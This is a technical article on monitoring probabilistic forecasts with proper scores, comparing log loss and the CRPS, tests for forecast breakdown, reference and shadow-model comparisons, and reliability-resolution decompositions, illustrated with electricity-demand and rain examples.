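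For the CRPS, the difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is normal with mean m and variance D² = 1 + s². Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, give the resulting expected score, which with lower scores better is

2Dφ(m/D) + m(2Φ(m/D) − 1) − s/√π.

When outcomes are standard normal, a perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of 1/√π = 0.564. Halving the forecast's standard deviation raises the expected CRPS to 0.892 − 0.282 = 0.610, doubling the standard deviation raises it to 1.784 − 1.128 = 0.656, and shifting the mean by 1 raises it to 1.399 − 0.564 = 0.835.

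| Fault in the forecast | Rise in log loss (nats) | Rise in CRPS | Outcomes needed, log loss | Outcomes needed, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.807 (57%) | 0.046 (8%) | 7 | 700 |
| Spread 2 instead of 1 | 0.318 (22%) | 0.092 (16%) | 44 | 175 |
| Mean off by 1 | 0.500 (35%) | 0.271 (48%) | 18 | 20 |

The percentages for log loss are a bit misleading because they depend on the unit of the outcome. If demand were measured in megawatts with a standard deviation of 1,000, the perfect score would be 8.33, and the same rise of 0.807 would be only 10%. It is better to compare each rise with the noise in the score. Under a correct forecast, the standard deviation of individual scores is 0.707 nats for log loss and 0.403 for CRPS. The last two columns give the number of independent outcomes after which the expected rise equals three standard errors of the average. This is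 a rough guide to how soon a fault shows up, not an alarm design.

A shifted mean shows up about equally fast in both scores. They differ most on overconfidence. A forecast with half the correct spread is the worst of the three faults under log loss and the mildest under the CRPS, and it takes about 100 times as many outcomes to show up in the CRPS as in log loss. A forecast that is too narrow gets a better CRPS than the correct one when the outcome is near the centre, and when the outcome is far away, the penalty grows only in proportion to the distance. Even a point forecast of the correct mean, which has no spread, raises the CRPS by only 0.234, less than a mean that is off by one standard deviation, although its log loss would be infinite.

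The CRPS penalises a doubled spread exactly twice as much as a halved one. Its divergence is symmetric, so forecasting a spread of 0.5 when the truth is 1 incurs the same penalty as forecasting 1 when the truth is 0.5. Multiplying every value by two turns the second case into forecasting 2 when the truth is 1, and doubles the penalty. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS penalises overestimating the scale more than underestimating it by the same factor in all families of distributions that differ only in scale, and that log loss typically does the reverse. They confirmed the pattern on forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, temperatures and retail sales.

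Log loss is therefore the better choice for an operator who mainly worries about overconfident forecasts, provided that the model issues a usable density and the data are clean. With the CRPS, a refit or software change that shrinks the intervals could go unnoticed for a long time. If the main worry is bias, the CRPS detects it almost as fast as log loss, and its value in megawatts or units sold is easier to explain to forecast users.

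The choice of score matters less when outcomes become more volatile but the forecast stays the same, because both raw scores then rise quickly. If the true standard deviation of demand grows from 1,000 to 1,500 MW, log loss rises by 0.625 nats and the CRPS by 310 MW, and these rises reach three standard errors after about 12 and 15 outcomes respectively. A refit could remove only the divergence, which is 35% of the rise in log loss but 9% of the rise in the CRPS. Refitting therefore looks much more worthwhile to an operator who uses log loss.

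### Where log loss breaks down

Log loss is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability, and a single infinite score makes the average permanently infinite. This happens easily with forecasts built from samples or histograms, since any outcome outside their range has probability zero.

The usual fix is clipping, which replaces very small probabilities with a floor. Suppose a team clips its yes-or-no forecasts to between 1% and 99%. The score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper, because all forecasts below 1% get the same score. If a model's forecasts for rare failures fell from 0.9% to zero, the score on the chart would not change.

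A cruder kind of clipping applies the floor only to the probability of whatever happened, and the resulting score isn't proper. If an event has a 1% chance, the honest forecast has an expected log loss of 0.056, while a forecast that rules the event out has one of 0.046. The floor limits the penalty when the event happens, and on all the other days the second forecast avoids the small loss that comes from giving the event a 1% chance. People also clip because some sequential tests need bounded scores, but they should check which version their software uses.

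It is cleaner to change the forecast than the score. A system can issue a mixture of 99% model and 1% broad reference distribution, such as the historical distribution. If the reference density is never zero, the mixture's log loss is finite, and mixing adds at most about 0.01 nats to any score. The operator then needs to use the mixture as the actual forecast, so that the score applies to what was issued.

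Log loss also needs a density, which many models don't supply. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares models that output histograms, quantiles or samples. To compute density-based scores for models without a histogram, it interpolates the cumulative distribution and cuts it into bins of equal width, so the score depends partly on the smoothing. Bosse advises against log loss for samples of counts, because the software estimates a continuous density from them.

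Finally, a single case can dominate the average. For a normal forecast, log loss grows with the square of the miss, so an outcome 10 standard deviations away has a log loss of about 51 nats. If a broken meter produces one such reading among 100 otherwise ordinary ones, the average log loss rises by 7 standard errors, compared with 2.2 for the CRPS. An operator might want to know about the broken meter, but an alarm meant for the model shouldn't depend on it. An outlier can also dominate the CRPS. In an example by Bolin and Wallin, two models forecast two quantities, and one outcome is more than five standard deviations from both models' forecasts. Both log loss and the CRPS give a better score to the model that is slightly less wrong about the outlier, even though the other model's forecast of the ordinary outcome is correct and ten times sharper.

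Bolin and Wallin propose a robust CRPS, which caps every distance |X − y| and |X − X′| at a fixed limit. The capped score stays proper, unlike log loss with crude clipping. In their simulations with 100 observations, adding a large random error to one observation made selecting the wrong model more likely with every score, but the effect was smaller with the capped scores.

### Tails and units in the CRPS

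The CRPS is much less sensitive than log loss to rare events that the model doesn't expect. Suppose that one outcome in 100 is a surge, centred 10 standard deviations above normal, and the rest follow a standard normal distribution. One model forecasts this mixture, and another always forecasts the standard normal. Their expected log losses are 1.47 and 1.92, but their expected CRPS values are 0.652 and 0.653. The surges raise the expected CRPS from 0.564 by almost the same amount for both models, so someone comparing them on the CRPS would see little reason to switch to the first.

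Log loss has limits here too. Waghmare and Ziegel report a result by Brehmer and Strokorb that applies to proper scores under weak conditions. For any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail whose divergence from it is arbitrarily small, so no average score is enough to confirm that a forecast's extreme tail is right.

One repair is the threshold-weighted CRPS, here with a weight of 1 above a threshold t and 0 below. According to the scoringrules documentation, it can be computed from an ensemble by replacing the outcome and every member below t with t, then taking the ordinary CRPS. In the surge example, with a threshold of 3, the ignorant model's score is 0.9% worse than the informed model's, compared with 0.14% for the ordinary CRPS. The weighting removes the part of the score that comes from ordinary days, but the difference is still small because forecasting 0% for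 an event with a 1% chance gives an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than forecasting 1%. Log loss, or a simple count of how often outcomes exceed the forecast's 99th percentile, is a better monitor for missed surges.

The other weakness of the CRPS is that it is measured in the units of the outcome, so large quantities dominate an average across series. Suppose a retailer forecasts sales of 100 products, 99 with a standard deviation of 1 unit and one with a standard deviation of 100. With perfect forecasts, that one product contributes half of the total CRPS. If the forecasts for ten of the other products developed a bias of one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 2.4%. Bolin and Wallin found the same effect in a model of daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, where removing the roughly 20 with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS.

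Averaging raw CRPS values gives large errors more weight, and whether that is a problem depends on the consequences of the errors. A grid operator has to cover missing megawatts wherever they occur, so large errors should count for more. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts by county, where weighting every county equally would put more importance on individuals in small counties. But for a retailer looking for broken forecasts, an average of raw CRPS values is a poor choice.

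The simplest repair is to divide each product's CRPS by a constant fixed in advance, such as its average over last year, which keeps the score proper. The method fails when a product's scale changes a lot within the monitoring period or when a product has no history.

Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS adjusts for scale in each forecast. With lower scores better, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

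The first term measures the forecast's error relative to its own spread, and the second penalizes that spread so that vague forecasts aren't rewarded. The rule is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean. It also solves most of the problem with overconfidence. For the three faults in the table, the scaled CRPS rises by 0.235, 0.137 and 0.240, and the rise reaches three standard errors after about 21, 61 and 20 outcomes. In Bolin and Wallin's simulations of a series with changing volatility, choosing models by scaled CRPS identified the correct one about as often as choosing by log loss, and considerably more often than choosing by ordinary CRPS.

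It can't score a forecast that has no spread, because the denominator is then zero. This happens when all the members of an ensemble agree, as they might for rainfall on a dry day. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends scale invariance to scores for extremes.

A third option is to transform the forecast and the outcome, usually by taking logarithms, and compute the CRPS on the new scale. For an increasing transformation v, this equals a threshold-weighted CRPS with the slope of v as the weight, so taking logarithms gives a weight of 1/x. A gap between the two curves near 10 units then counts 100 times as much as an equal gap near 1,000. Two products with the same relative spread get the same score, and the score remains strictly proper because the weight is positive everywhere. However, zero sales have no logarithm, and the usual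 fix of adding 1 to every value compresses differences among slow-selling products. Log loss doesn't require choosing a scale, because a transformation adds the same amount to every model's score for a given outcome.

### The winner depends on the score

In the table, the model with spread 2 scores better than the model with spread 0.5 under log loss but worse under the CRPS. More data would not change this, because these are expected scores. Propriety guarantees only that the perfect forecast beats both. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the scoring rule has to suit the application, since it determines which of two imperfect forecasts is preferable.

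ScoringBench tests models on 101 datasets with numerical outcomes, using a range of proper scores and measures of point accuracy. In its September 2026 results, the ranking of models depends on the score, and models that do well on point accuracy can rank lower on probabilistic scores. Scores from the same family tend to agree. Two recent pretrained models, ExaOneTabular and TabPFNv3, had average CRPS ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, so which of them takes first place on that score is close to chance. Landsgesell and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which the rank correlation between the Brier score and log loss was only 0.15.

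In a companion paper on fine-tuning such models, Landsgesell and colleagues construct an example with five point forecasts of a sine curve. One is 0.1 too high everywhere, and another is exact except on a stretch covering about 7% of the range, where it is 2 too high. They score the forecasts with a family of rules that raise the distances in the CRPS formula to a power. With an exponent of 0.2, the forecast with the rare large error ranks first. With an exponent of 2, which gives the squared error, it ranks fourth, and the forecast with the constant small error ranks first. Under the CRPS, where the exponent is 1, the forecast with the constant small error also does better, with an average score of 0.1 against 0.133.

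The paper also found that training a model on a score does not guarantee the best result on that score. A version fine-tuned with an exponent of 0.5 ranked among the best at every exponent tested, while versions trained with larger exponents were not consistently the best at their own exponents. A team that monitors the CRPS therefore can't assume that refitting on it will produce the best replacement, and should train candidates in several ways and compare their CRPS.

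## Telling a worse model from a harder period

The average of any proper score is the sum of an entropy and a divergence, and better modelling can reduce only the divergence. Suppose the weather moves evening demand around its usual level with a standard deviation of 2,000 MW, and the remaining unpredictable scatter has a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. A model that accounts for the weather correctly and forecasts a standard deviation of 1,000 MW has an expected CRPS of 564 MW and an expected log loss of 1.42, with demand in gigawatts.

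In an unsettled winter the scatter grows to 1,500 MW, and the model widens its forecasts accordingly. Every forecast still matches the true distribution, but the CRPS rises to 846 MW and log loss to 1.82. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) proves that, among distributions that differ only in location and scale, a perfect forecaster's expected CRPS is proportional to the spread, and that for normal forecasts the expected log loss rises with the logarithm of the spread.

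In a calm spring the scatter falls to 700 MW. The model narrows its forecasts correctly, but a fault in the weather feed makes every forecast mean 500 MW too low. The expected CRPS is 494 MW and the expected log loss is 1.32. Both are better than before the fault, but without it they would have been 395 MW and 1.06.

### Testing the raw score

*Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2005) gives a formal test for forecast breakdown, defined as significantly worse performance on new data than on the training data. Each new forecast's "surprise loss" is its loss minus the average loss in the training sample. The test statistic is the mean surprise loss over n forecasts, multiplied by √n and divided by an estimated standard deviation that allows for correlation between successive losses. If there has been no breakdown, the statistic is approximately standard normal,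 so a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

For a linear model and squared error, Giacomini and Rossi show that the mean surprise loss (the loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data) can be positive for three reasons: the coefficients have changed, the outcomes have become noisier, or the model overfitted its training data. Overfitting adds about 2kσ²/m, where k is the number of coefficients, m the number of training observations and σ² the noise variance. A model with 50 coefficients and 1,000 training observations would therefore have a mean surprise loss of about 10% of the noise variance even if the coefficients and the noise had not changed. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this term. An operator can avoid it by taking the baseline score from a validation period outside the training data.

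The test can't distinguish changed coefficients from noisier outcomes. Giacomini and Rossi argue that this matters less for interval and density forecasts, because a breakdown then means the forecasts are unreliable whatever the cause. That is true of a model with a fixed spread, but the winter model above would also fail the test, even though its forecasts were right in every hour.

The basic test also assumes that the analyst knows when the break might have happened. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) describes a later version by Rossi and Inoue that searches over a range of dates. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) notes that a long average can hide a short failure, and that several breaks can offset each other.

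### Realised minus expected score

If a forecast distribution P is correct, the outcome behaves like a draw from it, so the expected score is the entropy of P, S(P, P), which is computable before the outcome is known. The realised score minus this entropy should then average zero. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, use this difference to test calibration and call the procedure the entropy test.

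For a normal forecast, only the z²/2 term of log loss depends on the outcome, and its expected value under the forecast is ½. The excess is therefore

½(z² − 1).

If the forecast is calibrated, z is standard normal, so z² has mean 1 and variance 2, and the excess log score, (z² − 1)/2, has mean 0 and variance ½. Tuesday's demand was 1.2 standard deviations above the forecast mean, which gives an excess of 0.22. For the CRPS, the excess is E|X − y| − E|X − X′|, which was 1,312 − 1,128 = 184 MW on Tuesday. The CRPS excess can be estimated using only draws from the forecast, without its density.

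A positive average excess indicates overconfidence, and a negative one indicates forecasts that are too wide. The winter model's excess averages zero, as it should. The faulty spring model's excess averages 0.26 nats, which is three standard errors above zero after about 70 independent outcomes. Errors in neighbouring hours are rarely independent, so Knüppel and colleagues use a t-test with standard errors that allow for correlation over time. They illustrate the test with 1,000 simulated pairs of outcomes whose variance is twice what the forecasts stated, which gives an expected excess of 1 nat with a standard error of about 0.06.

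The same idea works for yes-or-no events. With the Brier score, the excess is (y − p)(1 − 2p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Spiegelhalter's z-test divides the sum of these terms by its standard deviation. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applies this test to forecasts with a binary target, and uses similar tests based on log loss and the CRPS for continuous targets. The factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, so the test would miss the error if a model's 50% forecasts came true 70% of the time.

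The check takes almost no extra work because it needs no second model, and it adjusts for difficulty case by case. But it misses several kinds of degradation, the most important of which is lost information. A model refitted without its weather feed issues the historical distribution, here with a standard deviation of 2,236 MW. These forecasts are calibrated, so their average excess is zero.

Faults can also cancel each other out in the average score. If the scatter is 1,000 MW, a forecast with a mean that is 500 MW off and a spread of 1,118 MW has an average z² of 1, so it shows no excess under log loss. Overconfidence in one season can also offset underconfidence in another, which is why Knüppel and colleagues recommend plotting the excess over time as well as testing its mean. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2019) gives an example from point forecasts. The US Federal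 Reserve's inflation forecasts ran too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades. A standard test for systematic errors over the whole period detected none (p = 0.81), but a test repeated in rolling windows rejected the forecasts.

Whether a forecast counts as overconfident also depends on the score. Knüppel and colleagues give the example of a forecast with the correct mean and variance but heavier tails than the normally distributed outcomes. It counts as overconfident under log loss but not under the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and variance.

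Finally, the average excess, S(P, Q) − S(P, P), differs from the loss that a better model could have avoided, S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q). If the scatter grows to 1,500 MW and the forecasts keep a spread of 1,000 MW, the average excess is 0.625 nats, but correcting the spread would reduce the average loss by only 0.22 nats. If the forecasts are too wide, the average excess is negative even though a better model would have a lower average loss.

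### Paired differences from a reference

Scoring a second forecast R on the same outcomes removes the entropy exactly, because

S(P, Q) − S(R, Q) = d(P, Q) − d(R, Q).

The second forecast can be simple. Common choices are the historical distribution for the season and hour, and persistence, which repeats the latest observed value, with a spread estimated from its past errors. If the historical distribution comes from the evaluation sample, its mean CRPS is the uncertainty component in the usual decomposition of the CRPS.

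The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has to judge whether its system is improving while the weather varies from year to year. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) use ERA5 forecasts as a reference. These come from a frozen version of ECMWF's system, so their skill changes with the weather but not with upgrades. To compare the CRPS, they turn each ERA5 forecast into a normal distribution, using the mean and standard deviation of ERA5 forecast errors over the previous 30 days.

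One measure of skill in forecasting rain and snow began to fall in 2022, but the ERA5 curve fell too, which suggested that the weather had become harder to predict. The difference between the two has since recovered almost to its highest level. The comparison can also show that an improvement came partly from easier weather. The error in forecasting a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead recently reached a record low, just under 150 km. The error relative to ERA5 had been roughly constant for several years, so Haiden and colleagues attribute part of the record to a more predictable season. A review published by ECMWF links lower scores in summer 2024 to natural variability, noting that the scores of other centres and of AI models fell too.

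The choice of reference matters because, although the entropy cancels, the reference's own divergence can change. In the demand example, the historical distribution has an expected CRPS of 1,262 MW in ordinary times, so the model's skill score is 55%. In the unsettled winter, the reference scores 1,415 MW and the perfect model 846 MW, and the skill falls to 40%. Ignoring the weather does less harm that winter because the weather explains a smaller share of the variation. In the calm spring, the faulty model's skill rises to 59%. A good reference is affected by the same difficulties as the model, as ERA5 is for ECMWF.

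### Why pairing cancels noise

The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If both forecasts do badly on the same days, the covariance is large and most of the noise cancels in the difference. For example, if a model's mean is off by 0.2 standard deviations, its expected log loss rises by 0.02, while single scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7. In the raw score, the rise would reach three standard errors after about 11,000 independent outcomes. If a correct model is scored on the same outcomes, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and 900 outcomes are enough.

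Subtracting a weak reference's score cancels much less of the variation in difficulty. In the demand example, the log losses of the model and the historical distribution have a correlation of only 0.2, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.89, against 0.71 for the model's loss alone. Subtracting this reference might still remove slow swings that affect both forecasts, but it adds noise from hour to hour.

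The classical tool for paired differences is a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. Lerch and colleagues set it out for probabilistic forecasts under any proper score. If d̄ is the mean difference over n cases, the statistic is

√n d̄ / σ̂,

where σ̂² estimates the long-run variance of the differences. If the two forecasts have equal expected scores, the statistic is approximately standard normal. For ideal forecasts made k steps ahead, errors can be correlated up to k − 1 steps apart, so the estimate of σ̂² includes the autocovariances up to that lag.

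These autocovariances can change the test's result. Suppose the deployed model's CRPS is on average 20 MW worse than a rival's over 720 hours, and the hourly differences have a standard deviation of 150 MW. If the hours were independent, the statistic would be 3.6. If the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring hours and fades geometrically at longer lags, the statistic is 1.2. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) cites a finding by McCracken that slowly fading correlation is the most common obstacle to using the test on real economic data.

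The test also checks whether the average difference is zero, but for monitoring, the operator often needs to know whether the model's advantage has shrunk. A good model that has beaten the historical distribution for years will go on beating it by a statistically significant margin long after it has started to decay. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test (2010) computes the mean difference in rolling windows and looks for unusually large values. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reports that, with the appropriate variance estimate, this test's power doesn't always increase with the size of the change. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) notes that the test uses fixed window lengths and horizons, so a brief episode may be hard to detect in a long window.

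The standard tests also assume that the sample size is fixed in advance. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) develops anytime-valid intervals for the average score difference, which hold however often someone checks them. The paper compares the Brier scores of FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The interval consistently favored the betting odds only after about 10,000 games, so it can take a long time to tell two good forecasters apart, even with paired scores.

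Larger faults show up much sooner. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) applied similar intervals to models of eight simulated systems. When the researchers inverted a model's probabilities, the intervals showed it to be worse than every reference after 30 to 80 observations on average. When they instead added a little noise and compared the model with the true probabilities, the results for three of the systems were still inconclusive after 1,000 observations.

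### The shadow model

A shadow model is a regularly updated copy of the deployed model that the operator scores but doesn't use. The paired difference between the two models' scores is the most direct measure of staleness, because it estimates how much better the forecasts would have been after a refit. If the shadow has fully adapted, its divergence is close to the minimum for this type of model, and the score difference is the deployed model's avoidable loss.

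*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) builds a retraining rule on this difference and tests it in simulations of a linear model. In each period, the simulations use five observations to update the shadow, another five for the monitor and another forty to measure the loss from waiting. Keeping the sets separate matters because a shadow scored on data it has already learned from would look too good. A live system can avoid this without separate sets by storing the shadow's forecast before its next update.

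Katz's rule uses only the positive part of the difference, together with a calibration step. A monitoring chart should show the signed difference, because it averages zero when two models are equally good. With normal noise, the positive part would average 0.4 standard deviations and look like a persistent loss.

The two models can also drift apart when the world has not changed, because the shadow model keeps learning. Katz found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their parameter estimates grows even without such a change, and corrected for this by subtracting the average divergence for a model of the same age. The effect on the scores is usually small. A model with k coefficients and n training observations has an expected log loss about k/(2n) above the minimum, which is 0.005 for 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations. Doubling the data would lower the expected loss by about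 0.0025.

A shadow can be slow to adapt to a real change. Suppose it refits every month on all the data since the start, and demand fell by 1,000 MW a month ago, after three stable years. The new month is one of 37, so with equal weights the shadow will correct the mean by only about 27 MW. Its scores will hardly differ from the deployed model's, although both models are badly wrong. Giving recent data more weight speeds up the correction but makes the shadow noisier in stable periods.

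The shadow model also requires a second training pipeline, with its own checks and failures, and Katz notes that it may be harder to maintain for richer models than for the linear one in the simulations. The two models usually read the same inputs, so if a feed breaks and both adapt to losing it, the difference between them will not reveal the broken feed.

The table gives the expected log loss in the demand example and the difference each comparison would show. The shadow model has fully adapted to the conditions in each row and uses the same feeds as the deployed model.

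| Situation | Raw log loss | Realised minus expected | Model minus historical distribution | Model minus shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 1.42 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Scatter up to 1,500 MW, spread correct | 1.82 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |
| Scatter up to 1,500 MW, spread still 1,000 MW | 2.04 | 0.62 | −0.30 | 0.22 |
| Scatter down to 700 MW, mean 500 MW too low | 1.32 | 0.26 | −0.86 | 0.26 |
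| Weather feed lost, model refitted without it | 2.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only comparison with the historical distribution reveals the lost feed, because the model no longer beats that baseline. This comparison pairs sensibly with the realised-minus-expected check, and neither needs a second trained model. If the realised score exceeds the expected score by more than usual, an operator can then use a shadow model or a one-off refit to find out how much of the loss is recoverable.

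### Seasons, horizons and the mix of cases

Forecast difficulty often varies with the season. Haiden and colleagues found that the CRPS of ECMWF's temperature forecasts exceeds 5 degrees about twice as often in winter as in summer. A chart of this frequency from July to January would show the forecasts getting much worse every year.

A 12-month running mean removes the seasonal cycle but reacts slowly to faults. A fault that raises the score by 10% moves the mean by less than 1% in the first month. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier reacts faster but relies on one year, which may have been unusually hard, as 2023 probably was for French demand. It is better to make seasonal comparisons on a paired difference or an excess, where much of the cycle has already cancelled.

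Scores also depend on the forecast horizon, so the operator should keep a separate record for each horizon. When ECMWF upgraded its system in November 2024, the CRPS for winter temperatures in the northern hemisphere improved by 11% one day ahead and by 2% ten days ahead. Errors are larger at long horizons, so a pooled average would mostly reflect the smaller improvement. If a retailer that forecasts one week ahead starts forecasting four weeks ahead as well, its pooled score will worsen immediately, even though no model has degraded.

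The same holds for groups of cases. In the earlier retail example, the average CRPS rose from 3.6 to 6.0 only because the share of novelties grew. Averaging within each group and combining the averages with fixed weights, here 80% for staples and 20% for novelties, keeps the score at 3.6. If the average for staples then rose from 2 to 2.5, the fixed-weight score would rise to 4.0, and the increase could be traced to the staples. As with any selection of cases, the groups must not depend on the outcome.

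Paired score differences also need careful interpretation. Rossi shows with simple linear examples that both a model's error and its advantage over another model can change while the relation between predictor and outcome stays constant. Suppose the outcome equals a predictor plus noise of variance 1. A model that ignores the predictor has an expected squared error of 2 when the predictor's variance is 1 and 5 when it is 4. A model that uses the predictor has an expected squared error of 1 in both cases. The gap grows from 1 to 4, although neither the models nor the relation between predictor and outcome has changed.

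Weights can also restrict a monitor to the cases that matter. In a simulated lending process, Henzinger and colleagues gave a model the wrong shares of applicants from two groups but the right chance that each group would get a loan. An unweighted monitor flagged the model, but one that scored only the lending decisions did not. The second monitor's intervals took longer to narrow because it used fewer cases. Intervals also narrow slowly for small groups, and a new product line has no earlier score to compare with. For new groups, the operator can start with the realised-minus-expected check, which needs no history.

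## Splitting CRPS into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The realised-minus-expected check misses lost information, and the comparison with the historical distribution can move when nothing is wrong with the model. A score decomposition looks for miscalibration and lost information at once, using only the model's own forecasts and the outcomes. It writes the mean score as

reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

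The reliability component is the part of the score due to miscalibration, so lower is better. The resolution component is the improvement in score from distinguishing between different situations, so higher is better. The uncertainty component is the mean score of always forecasting the overall distribution of the outcomes, and no model can change it.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the first such split in 1973, for the Brier score. It applies to forecasts that take only a few distinct values. Group the cases by forecast value. For group k, let P be the forecast, n the number of cases and f the share of those cases in which the event happened. With N cases in all and an overall event frequency of f̄, the mean Brier score equals

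Σ (n/N)(f − P)² − Σ (n/N)(f − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄),

where the sums run over the groups. The three terms are the reliability, the resolution and the uncertainty.

Suppose a model forecasts rain with probability 0.2 on half of the days and 0.8 on the other half. At first it rains on 30% of the 0.2 days and 70% of the 0.8 days. Later the climate or the instruments change, and the rates drift to 40% and 60%.

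| Period | Rain after a 0.2 forecast | Rain after a 0.8 forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 30% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| After the drift | 40% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The drift changed two components because the two groups of days became more alike while the forecasts stayed as far apart as before. Replacing the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.4 and 0.6 would lower the score from 0.28 to 0.24. Before the drift, the same kind of correction, to 0.3 and 0.7, would have given 0.21. The 0.03 difference between the corrected scores reflects information that the forecasts no longer contain, which recalibration can't recover.

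Monitoring only the forecasts or only the weather would also miss the drift, because the model still issues 0.2 and 0.8 equally often and it still rains on half of all days.

### The general recipe

Murphy's original derivation was long and geometrical. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, replaces it with three mean scores on the same outcomes:

1. Score the original forecasts.
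2. Recalibrate the forecasts, which means replacing each one by the distribution of the outcomes that followed forecasts like it, and score the result.
3. Score a forecaster who always issues the overall distribution of the outcomes.

Reliability is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the original score for any scoring rule, because the second and third scores cancel. For the Brier score, the differences equal Murphy's terms. Within a group, the mean squared distance of the outcomes from P exceeds their mean squared distance from f by (f − P)².

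Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that the split works for every proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel state it with the entropy H and the divergence d. If Q is the distribution of the outcome given the forecast P, and R is the overall distribution of the outcome, then the expected score is

E d(P, Q) − E d(R, Q) + H(R).

For the rain forecasts, log loss splits into 0.028 − 0.082 + 0.693 = 0.639 before the drift and 0.105 − 0.020 + 0.693 = 0.778 after it. The pattern is the same as for the Brier score, although here reliability accounts for more than half of the rise.

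This decomposition refines the earlier identity, in which the expected score was entropy plus divergence. If we condition only on the forecast, the divergence is reliability and the entropy is uncertainty minus resolution. Losing a predictor therefore lowers resolution.

The same steps apply to the CRPS. The third is easy because the mean CRPS of the overall distribution is half the average distance between two outcomes picked at random from the record, which can be calculated directly from the data. The second is harder because a model that issues a normal distribution with a new mean and standard deviation every hour almost never issues the same forecast twice, so there is no group of identical forecasts to average over. The versions of the CRPS split differ in how they handle this problem.

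### Hersbach's formula for ensembles

In 2000 Hersbach published a formula for ensembles that avoids the recalibration step. It uses the gaps between neighbouring members.

Sort the m members of one forecast from lowest to highest. Between member ℓ and the next one up, the forecast's cumulative probability is p = ℓ/m. Let α be the length of the part of this gap that lies below the outcome, and β the length of the part above it. By the definition of the CRPS as an integral, the part below contributes p² per unit of length and the part above contributes (1 − p)². The CRPS of one case is therefore

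Σ [α p² + β (1 − p)²].

The sum includes the two intervals outside the ensemble. If the outcome falls below every member, the distance up to the lowest member counts as a β with p = 0. If it falls above every member, the distance down to the highest member counts as an α with p = 1.

Next, average α and β over all cases, separately for each gap. Let g be the sum of the two averages, which is the average width of the gap, and let o be the average β divided by g. This o is roughly the frequency with which the outcome fell below the gap, so it should be close to p when the ensemble is calibrated. A little algebra turns the mean CRPS into

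Σ g (o − p)² + Σ g o (1 − o).

The first sum is the reliability. The second is what Hersbach called the potential CRPS, the score that would remain if the reliability were zero. Resolution is the uncertainty minus the potential CRPS. (For the outer stretches, o is the frequency of outcomes below the lowest member or below the highest member, and g is the average length of the stretch in the cases where the outcome did fall outside.)

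Two evenings of three-member demand forecasts show the arithmetic. On the first, the members are 59, 60 and 62 gigawatts (GW) and demand is 61 GW. On the second, the members are 55, 57 and 58 GW and demand is 54 GW.

| Gap | p | α, β on evening 1 | α, β on evening 2 | g | o | g(o − p)² | g o(1 − o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest member | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
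| Lowest to middle | 1/3 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Middle to highest | 2/3 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.333 |

The reliability is 0.417 GW and the potential CRPS is 0.917 GW. They add up to 1.333 GW, the mean of the two evenings' scores of 0.667 and 2.000. The resolution is the uncertainty of 1.75 GW minus the potential CRPS, which gives 0.833 GW.

Leutbecher (2016) points out in *Ensemble Verification II*, an ECMWF training handout, that the mean CRPS of two months together is the weighted average of the two monthly means, but its components don't combine this way. To get the components for a quarter, an operator has to average the α and β lengths over the whole quarter and apply the formula again. This requires storing only a few running totals per gap.

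The formula also has a continuous form for models that issue full distributions, which *Improving probabilistic wind speed forecasting using M-Rice distribution and spatial data integration* (2023) derives for wind speeds. The sum over gaps becomes an integral over the probability p, and o becomes a weighted share of PIT values at or below p, in which forecasts that are widely spread at that level count more. Hersbach's reliability therefore roughly measures how uneven the PIT histogram is, in the units of the outcome.

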